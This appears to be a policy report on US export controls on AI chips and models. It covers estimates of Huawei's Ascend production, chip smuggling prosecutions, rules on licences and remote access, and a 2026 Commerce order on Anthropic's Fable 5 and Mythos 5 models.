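Huawei has designed around the HBM shortage. The Ascend 950PR, in production since early 2026, appears to use memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but can read it only half as fast. Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads. The model then writes its answer a little at a time and has to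 keep rereading its parameters, which requires faster memory. Huawei saves its HBM for a second version, the 950DT, which is intended for this stage.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up its sources of memory. The estimate for 2026 has four parts.

Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which do not use HBM. Epoch AI judges that CXMT can supply the memory for them.

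Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make another 430,000 chips with its stockpiled HBM. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of them in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million. At the same failure rate, that is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because memory smuggled in during 2025 would have left more of the stockpile unused.

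Epoch AI's estimate includes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. This figure draws on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of that output, plus everything from XMC, a much smaller producer. It treats 30,000 as the rate reached in December rather than the average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Without these two adjustments, the figure would be four times as high, at almost a million chips.

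Epoch AI estimates that 80,000 chips contain newly smuggled HBM, but calls this result highly speculative. It looked at the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling, and treated the unusual part of that revenue as sales of HBM at $15 a gigabyte.

The total is 1.5 million chips. In H100-equivalents, a 950 comes to about 0.505, and the published total implies about 0.79 for a 910C.

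| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

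Foreign HBM accounts for 43% of Huawei's computing power in this table, and Chinese HBM accounts for 14%. Most of the foreign HBM comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026.

### The projections to 2030

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. The 1% ratio hides a change in what holds Huawei back:

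| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei supplied only with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

China catches up quickly in memory, while Nvidia's chips pull further ahead of Huawei's. By 2028, a ban on HBM will therefore matter less than it does now, and the controls that keep SMIC on older processes will matter more. Huawei does better when output is measured by the combined memory bandwidth of its chips, with its output from Chinese HBM rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

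Epoch AI also considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supply to it. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is rougher and uses deliberately generous assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, against the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM, which would give them 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026. In this scenario, Huawei puts the memory into a chip whose specifications it hasn't published, so Epoch AI assumes that performance will keep doubling with each generation. The result is 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

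Huawei looks weak in these comparisons partly because Nvidia's output grows so fast. Even so, 12–18 million H100-equivalents is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is due to ship in 2026. Epoch AI's projection is reassuring for officials who want to preserve an American lead, but much less so for anyone who wants to keep China below a fixed level of computing power.

### Why other estimates differ

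In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a separate forecast in December 2025, using a median case based on the higher published estimates and a high case with twice as many chips.

| | Epoch AI | Patel and colleagues | McGuire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 805,000 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) |
| Huawei chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | At most 300,000 without foreign HBM; over 5 million if HBM were plentiful | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
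| Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Under 4% | Not estimated | Under 3% (high case about 4%) |

McGuire's "very aggressive" estimate for 2025 matches the figure the other two consider most likely. The US Commerce Department's estimate at the time was 200,000 chips. Official and median estimates of Chinese production may therefore have been too low by a factor of two to four, though Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia even at the higher estimates.

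Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI largely agree about the supply of Chinese HBM in 2026. One estimates that it will be enough for 240,000 chips, and the other for 250,000–300,000. Their overall figures differ widely because Epoch AI also counts chips that use stockpiled foreign HBM and chips with slower memory, which together make up almost four-fifths of its total. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and thought chips with slower memory unsuitable for leading models.

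McGuire's main disagreement with Patel and colleagues is about SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. McGuire suspects that TSMC made the dies for most, or possibly all, Ascend chips up to then. McGuire's evidence is that Huawei's new 950 is less powerful than the 910C, as one would expect if SMIC couldn't make the older chip in volume. A teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C is consistent with this view, but also with Epoch AI's view that Huawei used both suppliers and then chose smaller dies to improve SMIC's yield.

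Each of the main assumptions affects the estimate differently:

- **Processor yield** makes little difference while SMIC has capacity to spare. Packaging yield matters more, because a failed package wastes scarce memory. If it were 60% instead of 80%, each batch of HBM would make a quarter fewer chips.
- **Wafer allocation** matters less than one might expect. If CXMT and XMC made twice as much HBM in 2026, Huawei's total would rise by 121,000 H100-equivalents, to about 4.4% of Nvidia's.
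- **Chips without HBM** make up the largest part of the estimate, and their number comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. If Huawei ships only half of them, its total falls to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3%.
- **Performance per chip** is probably too high on paper. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C does 60% as well as an H100. The 430,000 910Cs would then be worth 258,000 H100s, not 340,000.

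Epoch AI also assumes that memory, rather than processor dies or packaging, limits production through 2028. Huawei's reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies casts doubt on this, because it is enough for only 800,000 two-die chips, while Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950s. If the target is correct and covers all the dies for the 950, Huawei's total would be closer to 740,000 H100-equivalents, even if leftover TSMC dies were enough for every 910C.

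None of these changes brings Huawei close to Nvidia's 2026 output. To reach even 10% of that output, Huawei would need to make another 2.8 million 950s, almost three times the number already in the estimate.

The memory limit will be easier to test in 2027, when the stockpile should be gone. If Epoch AI's assumptions hold for another year and yield doesn't improve, China will make enough HBM for roughly 800,000 chips like the 950DT, or fewer if Huawei's next model needs more memory. If Huawei ships well over a million Ascends with HBM that year, the estimate is too low, and teardowns could show why. Samsung or SK hynix memory in the new chips would point to smuggling or a larger stockpile, while CXMT memory would mean that China had learned faster than expected how to make HBM. Teardowns of the 950 can also settle the argument about SMIC. If Huawei delivers hundreds of thousands of them with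 dies made by SMIC, then SMIC can make Ascend dies in volume, even if McGuire is right to suspect that it made few or none of the earlier ones.

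## Controlling finished chips and rented computing

Few companies can supply a leading AI chip, and nearly all of those outside China depend on TSMC. Finished chips still do much worse than chipmaking tools on the rest of the checklist, although the number of suppliers alone would make them about as easy to control. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, or about 45,000 for each of those machines. Smugglers who got hold of one Nvidia chip in a thousand would have 5,900, enough for a sizeable training cluster, while the same share of ASML's immersion machines would be less than one machine.

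Chips also change hands more easily. Customers buy them from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world. Once installed, a chip can run for years without a visit from its maker, and its owner can rent it remotely to someone in another country.

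### Where to draw the line

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Data exchange matters because developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly share their results.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower links, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for its main server versions, with TPP calculated from the speed without sparsity.

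| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. It also set lower limits that took performance density into account. Rhodium Group's *All In* calls the range between the two sets of limits a grey zone, where sellers had to notify BIS before exporting chips to China.

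The grey zone began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside the zone. Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but restored the fast links and given it faster memory.

The H20's memory made it much more useful than its TPP suggests. When a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each writes an answer for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token (a word or part of a word). The H100's memory is fast enough to do this about 48 times a second, and the H20's about 57 times. Processing a prompt depends on arithmetic speed instead. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations, which at peak speed takes an H100 0.7 seconds and an H20 4.7 seconds. The H20 is also much slower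 at training. If a company serves many users at once, arithmetic speed matters more for writing answers too, and the H20 loses some of its advantage.

An export limit based only on arithmetic speed becomes a worse guide to a chip's performance as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows elevenfold in five years and memory bandwidth less than threefold. Memory increasingly constrains a chip's performance, but the 2023 limits did not cover it.

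US officials partly corrected this in April 2025, when they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Rhodium Group had warned that BIS could watch how chipmakers selling in the grey zone worked around the limits and then tighten them. But in July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

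Designing a chip to fit under a limit is legal, and it is easy to spot because the maker publishes the specifications. Such a chip usually has a total processing performance (TPP) slightly below the threshold and is sold in only one country. Lying about performance is harder to detect because someone would have to test the chips.

### Selling better chips under licence

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January, allowing case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies.

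Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could reduce the gap in performance between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. "Uncontrolled" is too strong for the H200, though, because each sale still needs a licence and the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as much of the product, measured by total computing power, as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
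- The sales must not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from American users.
- A US-based laboratory with no stake in the sale must test each shipment in the United States before export. It can test a sample.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Military users may not have access.

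The volume cap is based on all units of the product shipped in the United States from its launch until the licence application. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China. American companies now mainly want newer chips, so their H200 total and the cap are probably growing slowly.

The cap also rules out a successor to the H20, because exports are limited to half of American sales and a chip made only for China has none. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, this favours Nvidia and AMD over smaller companies, but even those two would find it hard to export on a large scale. The condition on foundry capacity looks particularly hard to satisfy, because TSMC cannot meet all the demand for advanced chips and making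 almost any H200 might displace another chip.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. In the first weeks, however, Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October, although Washington was by then willing to license them. When the H200 rule came out in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip could not enter the country. In late February, Nvidia told investors that US officials had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

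Beijing probably wanted to reserve orders for Huawei and other Chinese designers. This weakens one of the main arguments for selling, that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them and give Huawei less business. A government that wants domestic chips can refuse American ones, or let in just enough to cover a shortage.

Supporters of the sales also argue that the revenue pays for research. This argument is weaker while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere. The rule is meant to ensure that American customers are supplied first.

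The main argument against selling H200s to China is that they would add to its computing power without displacing Huawei's chips. Huawei's output in 2026 depends mostly on how much memory it can get, so it would probably sell every chip it made anyway. Epoch AI estimates the new supply at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which 500,000 H200s would increase by 57%. Each H200 also contains six stacks of HBM, so the sale would bring China 3 million stacks, more than the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026, even though BIS bans selling the same memory separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also warns that H200 sales would help Chinese companies develop better frontier models.

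In 2026, American chip sales would mostly relieve a shortage that the controls had created. The argument for selling would be stronger if Huawei had more chips than customers, because American sales could then take business from it and slow its progress.

Cheating on these licences would be easiest to detect at the buyer's end. Inspectors might find fewer H200s in a data centre than the exporter had sent there, or users the exporter had not listed. A Chinese army tender for H200s would be weaker evidence, because it would show demand but not delivery.

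### Resale and smuggling

A Chinese company that can't get a licence can look for chips in a country to which exports don't need one. In the simplest scheme, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers, says it will use them there, and sends them on to China. The seller breaks the law only if it knows about the plan or ignores warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters who see such "red flags" must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is liable too, but US prosecutors usually need another government's help to arrest anyone or see its records.

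Chinese companies also bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence for these sales, wherever the subsidiary is. The AI Diffusion Rule reorganised the licence requirements, and after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, some sellers apparently treated the sales as needing no licence. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. Tolomia (2026) reports in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that Nvidia said the guidance made no difference to it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter about the requirement. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had. One person in the supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold this way, though nobody has published a count.

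Under the H200 rule, BIS may review a Chinese company's application case by case if the H200s are for Shanghai but, oddly, will presumptively refuse the same chips for a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia.

Unlisted affiliates of companies on the Entity List are a problem for controls on chips as well as tools. In 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates of certain listed companies, but it then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). While the suspension lasts, BIS has to identify and list such affiliates one by one.

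The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro, the American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, they used a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Avellar and Grunewald write that the men allegedly deceived inspectors by filling a site with replica servers that did not work, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers on them, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These allegations have not been proven in court.

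In another case, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network had workers at American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the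 Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

BIS has few resources for such cases, which Avellar and Grunewald blame on a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau in the 2027 financial year, less than a fifth of what the front company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers. More money would help, but BIS would still have to track millions of chips through hundreds of small companies in other countries.

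### Checking where the chips are

Some checks could therefore rely on exporters, independent auditors or the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for six.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge papers |
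| Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive and intrusive |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | The owner can stage or fake the picture |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Intrusive, and new to export controls |
| Timing a chip's replies to nearby servers | High | Does not work during shipping or storage |
| Investigating the buyer's ownership | Medium | Works before the sale, but not afterwards |

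Visits and return requests don't have to cover every chip. If a company has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that a random sample of n will include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors who sample 60 chips have a 95% chance of exposing a company that has diverted 5% of its chips. If the company has diverted only 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and they need to sample about 300 to get back to 95%.

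Inspectors must draw the sample from a reliable list. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies shipped, not what is in a building now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors also have to test whether the equipment works, because the replicas in the alleged Super Micro scheme carried plausible serial numbers.

Timing a chip's replies is the most promising way to check its location because it can run continuously without anyone visiting. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signing key is secret and built into the chip's hardware, so another device cannot answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can delay them but not speed them up. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds,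 the signal has gone at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China, whose nearest large territory is about 2,000 kilometres away.

Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to servers works well for Singapore but less well for places near the Chinese border, such as Hanoi, where a few milliseconds of ordinary network delay could hide a move into China. The servers have to be close to the data centres, and the chip's key has to stay secret. A chip that stops replying may have been moved to China or may have broken, so someone has to follow up.

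If exporters adopted the method widely, they could keep track of chips after the sale, as makers of lithography machines do by seeing their machines regularly. The method would not show who was using a chip, so a Chinese company could still rent one that had never left its declared location. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require companies to build location checks into exported AI chips. Its effect on smuggling would depend on whether a software update could add the checks to older chips, because smugglers would otherwise prefer those chips.

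### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid most of these obstacles by renting computing power. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies rented chips on a large scale. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider.

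The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the export of chips to overseas data centres, but does not make renting those chips an export. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. About 760 H100s, with a TPP of 15,832 each, reach this threshold, as do about 330 Blackwell B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each. If INF Tech and Tencent rented B200s, INF Tech's contract was about seven times the threshold and Tencent's was about 45 times.

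Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings. An operator that buys chips first and finds Chinese customers later also needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

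The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports. The table shows how the two requirements apply to some invented cases.

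| Data centre | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| 500 H100s in Japan, rented to a Chinese AI company | No: below the threshold |
| Two linked centres in Japan with 500 H100s each, all rented to Chinese AI companies | Yes: together they provide 15.8 million TPP |
| 500 H100s in Malaysia, owned and used by a Malaysian bank | Yes: Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, owned by an American company and rented to Malaysian firms | No, but BIS must receive reports |
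| The same 1,000 H100s, rented to a Chinese AI company | Yes: the exemption for American companies covers only the country requirement |
| 1,000 H100s in the United States, rented to a Chinese AI company | No: the rule covers overseas data centres |

A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so about 750 H100s could repeat the run in roughly five months. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing, and the rule should make them much harder to train on rented chips abroad. But it does little to stop a Chinese company from developing smaller models or renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

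Auditors could detect orders split in this way by looking for new companies with no obvious business that each rented slightly less than the threshold, paid from the same accounts or moved similar data between sites. Measuring power use would not help much, because 760 H100s and their servers draw only about one megawatt, a small part of a large data centre's supply. To check the recommender exemption, auditors would have to compare the work run on the chips with what the customer had declared, because the same chips can train a shopping system or a language model. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer as moderately effective.

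A sudden rise in orders from countries that neighbour the five but have no licence requirement would suggest that resellers had moved there. American-owned data centres in the five countries might also receive more chips than their power supply could run. BIS could detect this from the monthly reports if it has the staff to read them.

BIS has leverage over the data centres even though they are hard to monitor. Operators need the next generation of chips to stay competitive, and American companies design nearly all of them. A threat to withhold future supplies therefore matters much more than a fine that a foreign company may refuse to pay. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

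It is less clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will use these powers firmly. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS, which must enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau itself, had written it and directed its release. AsiaOne also reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while BIS neither enforced nor replaced the old rule.

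Congress has considered a broader approach. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the bill would extend the legal definition of an export to include remote access. BIS could then regulate cloud services directly, including those run from data centres in the United States, make providers verify their customers, and penalise those that broke the rules. Carnegie argues for restricting access to data centres overseas and in the United States together, because Chinese companies that lose access to chips in Malaysia or Japan could otherwise try to rent them in Virginia. The bill was still pending when Carnegie published its analysis in May. The November rule has since restricted overseas access without the bill, but it does not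 cover data centres in the United States.

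## Controlling software and AI models

Someone who obtains one leaked copy of a program has the whole program and can copy it for everyone else, whereas smugglers who divert 1% of a country's exported chips supply the buyer with only that 1%. A software control therefore has to stop nearly every leak, but a chip control can still work if some chips are smuggled.

Carrick Flynn's objections to controlling AI software, which were cheap copying, open publication and the large number of capable developers, apply unevenly to the four things that people call software in this debate:

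- **Chip-design software:** the programs that engineers use to lay out and check a chip.
- **Programming platforms:** the software that developers need to run their programs on a particular company's AI chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN.
- **Published code and methods:** the papers and programs that explain how to build and train AI models.
- **Model weights:** the numbers that a model acquires in training, without which its output is meaningless.

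The table runs each of them through the checklist. The last column covers closed weights, which the developer keeps secret.

| What to check | Chip-design software | CUDA and CANN | Published code and methods | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | None for the most advanced chips | One for each company's chips | Anyone with a copy | Few at the frontier, more just behind it |
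| Time for a new supplier to enter | Many years | Years | None | Months or years, given enough chips |
| Concealment and resale | Easy to copy, harder to keep using | Easy: free to download | Nothing to conceal | Easy: one file |
| Dependence on servicing | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Clarity of specification | High | High | Low | Moderate: training can be measured, ability less so |
| Civilian demand | Chip designers only | Mass market | Mass market | Mass market for using the model, little for the file |

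### Chip-design software and the 2025 cut-off

Chip-design software is easier to control than other software and AI models because a stolen copy soon loses much of its value. The program normally checks with a licence server that its time-limited licence is still valid. A pirate may get round this check but won't receive the vendor's updates. Each new manufacturing process has its own design rules, such as how close together two wires can run, and vendors work with foundries to build these rules into their programs. An old copy therefore lacks the rules for newer processes, though it may still work for older ones.

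The three big chip-design software vendors' share of sales in China fell from over 90% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, according to TechNode (2025). At that pace, they would still have about half the Chinese market in 2040. But new Chinese vendors can draw on the incumbents' former staff. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) describes a company led by people from Synopsys and Cadence that was already preparing to list its shares.

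Losing access to chip design software doesn't necessarily stop a company from designing chips. The United States has restricted Huawei's access to American design tools since 2020, but Huawei has kept designing AI chips.

In May 2025 the United States extended the restriction to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed it through letters to the vendors, dated 23 May for Siemens and 29 May for Synopsys. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the United States was retaliating because China had choked off exports of rare earths. These are metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, and China refines most of the world's supply.

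After talks in London in June, Washington agreed to lift its curbs on chip-design software, jet engines and ethane, and Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports. On 2 July BIS told Synopsys that it had rescinded the restrictions, effective immediately (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens said it had also restored full access and resumed sales (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025).

The software gave Washington leverage because Chinese designers had no quick replacement. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, since a lasting one would have been so disruptive. But Beijing had the same kind of leverage, and Washington used up its own to regain supplies it had received before the dispute. A state that counts suppliers before imposing a control should therefore also count its own suppliers of anything the other side might withhold.

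The five-week ban on design software was too short to hold back Chinese chip design by much, since a leading chip takes years to develop. But it warned customers that they could lose their tools overnight, which gave Chinese designers a reason to switch. The Wire China reports that the ban benefited Chinese developers of design software. Reinsch and colleagues see a slow decline in the American share of this market.

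### Platforms and published code

Nvidia gives CUDA away to anyone who wants to program its chips, so a control on the software alone would achieve little. CUDA matters for export controls because it makes switching to another company's chips expensive.

Most AI developers write in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch. Beneath the framework, CUDA provides routines that run each operation quickly on an Nvidia chip. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers need equivalent routines in CANN. If a routine is missing or slow, they have to write their own and check that the model still gives the same results.

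The cost of moving from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN is largely one-off, so it deters small buyers more than large ones. Suppose that moving a company's models to CANN takes $20 million of engineers' time. That adds $20,000 per chip if the company buys 1,000 chips, but only $200 if it buys 100,000. The largest Chinese AI companies can afford to switch, and a company that cannot get Nvidia chips has to switch. Each company that switches also finds faults in CANN that Huawei can fix for the next company. Controls on Nvidia's chips therefore weaken the barrier that CUDA creates, although developers who rent Nvidia chips or still own some have reason to keep using CUDA.

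US export controls exempt published code, meaning software that its developers have made widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) connects this exemption with the constitutional protection of free access to information. There is also a practical reason not to control code. BIS observed in January 2025 that a model's design and supporting code are often public, and that reverse-engineering them can be much easier than training new weights, so it chose to control chips and weights instead.

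### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first US control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

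An H100 performs just under 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 H100s. DeepSeek V3's final training run took about 4% as many chip-hours.

Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have refused one, except for 18 partner countries including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those countries could have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. A new version of the foreign direct product rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. The controls did not restrict who could use a model remotely by sending it prompts.

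BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that the benefits of publishing them, including for independent safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free.

The exemption for weaker closed models worked as a foreign availability test that updated automatically, because the control would have covered fewer closed models whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger open-weight one. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It thought controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective because foreign developers would keep supplying them.

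Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, so the control on weights had no practical effect. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed entry 4E091.

### The Mythos and Fable letter

By then the US government had tried a much broader control on two models. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

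Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

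The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks.

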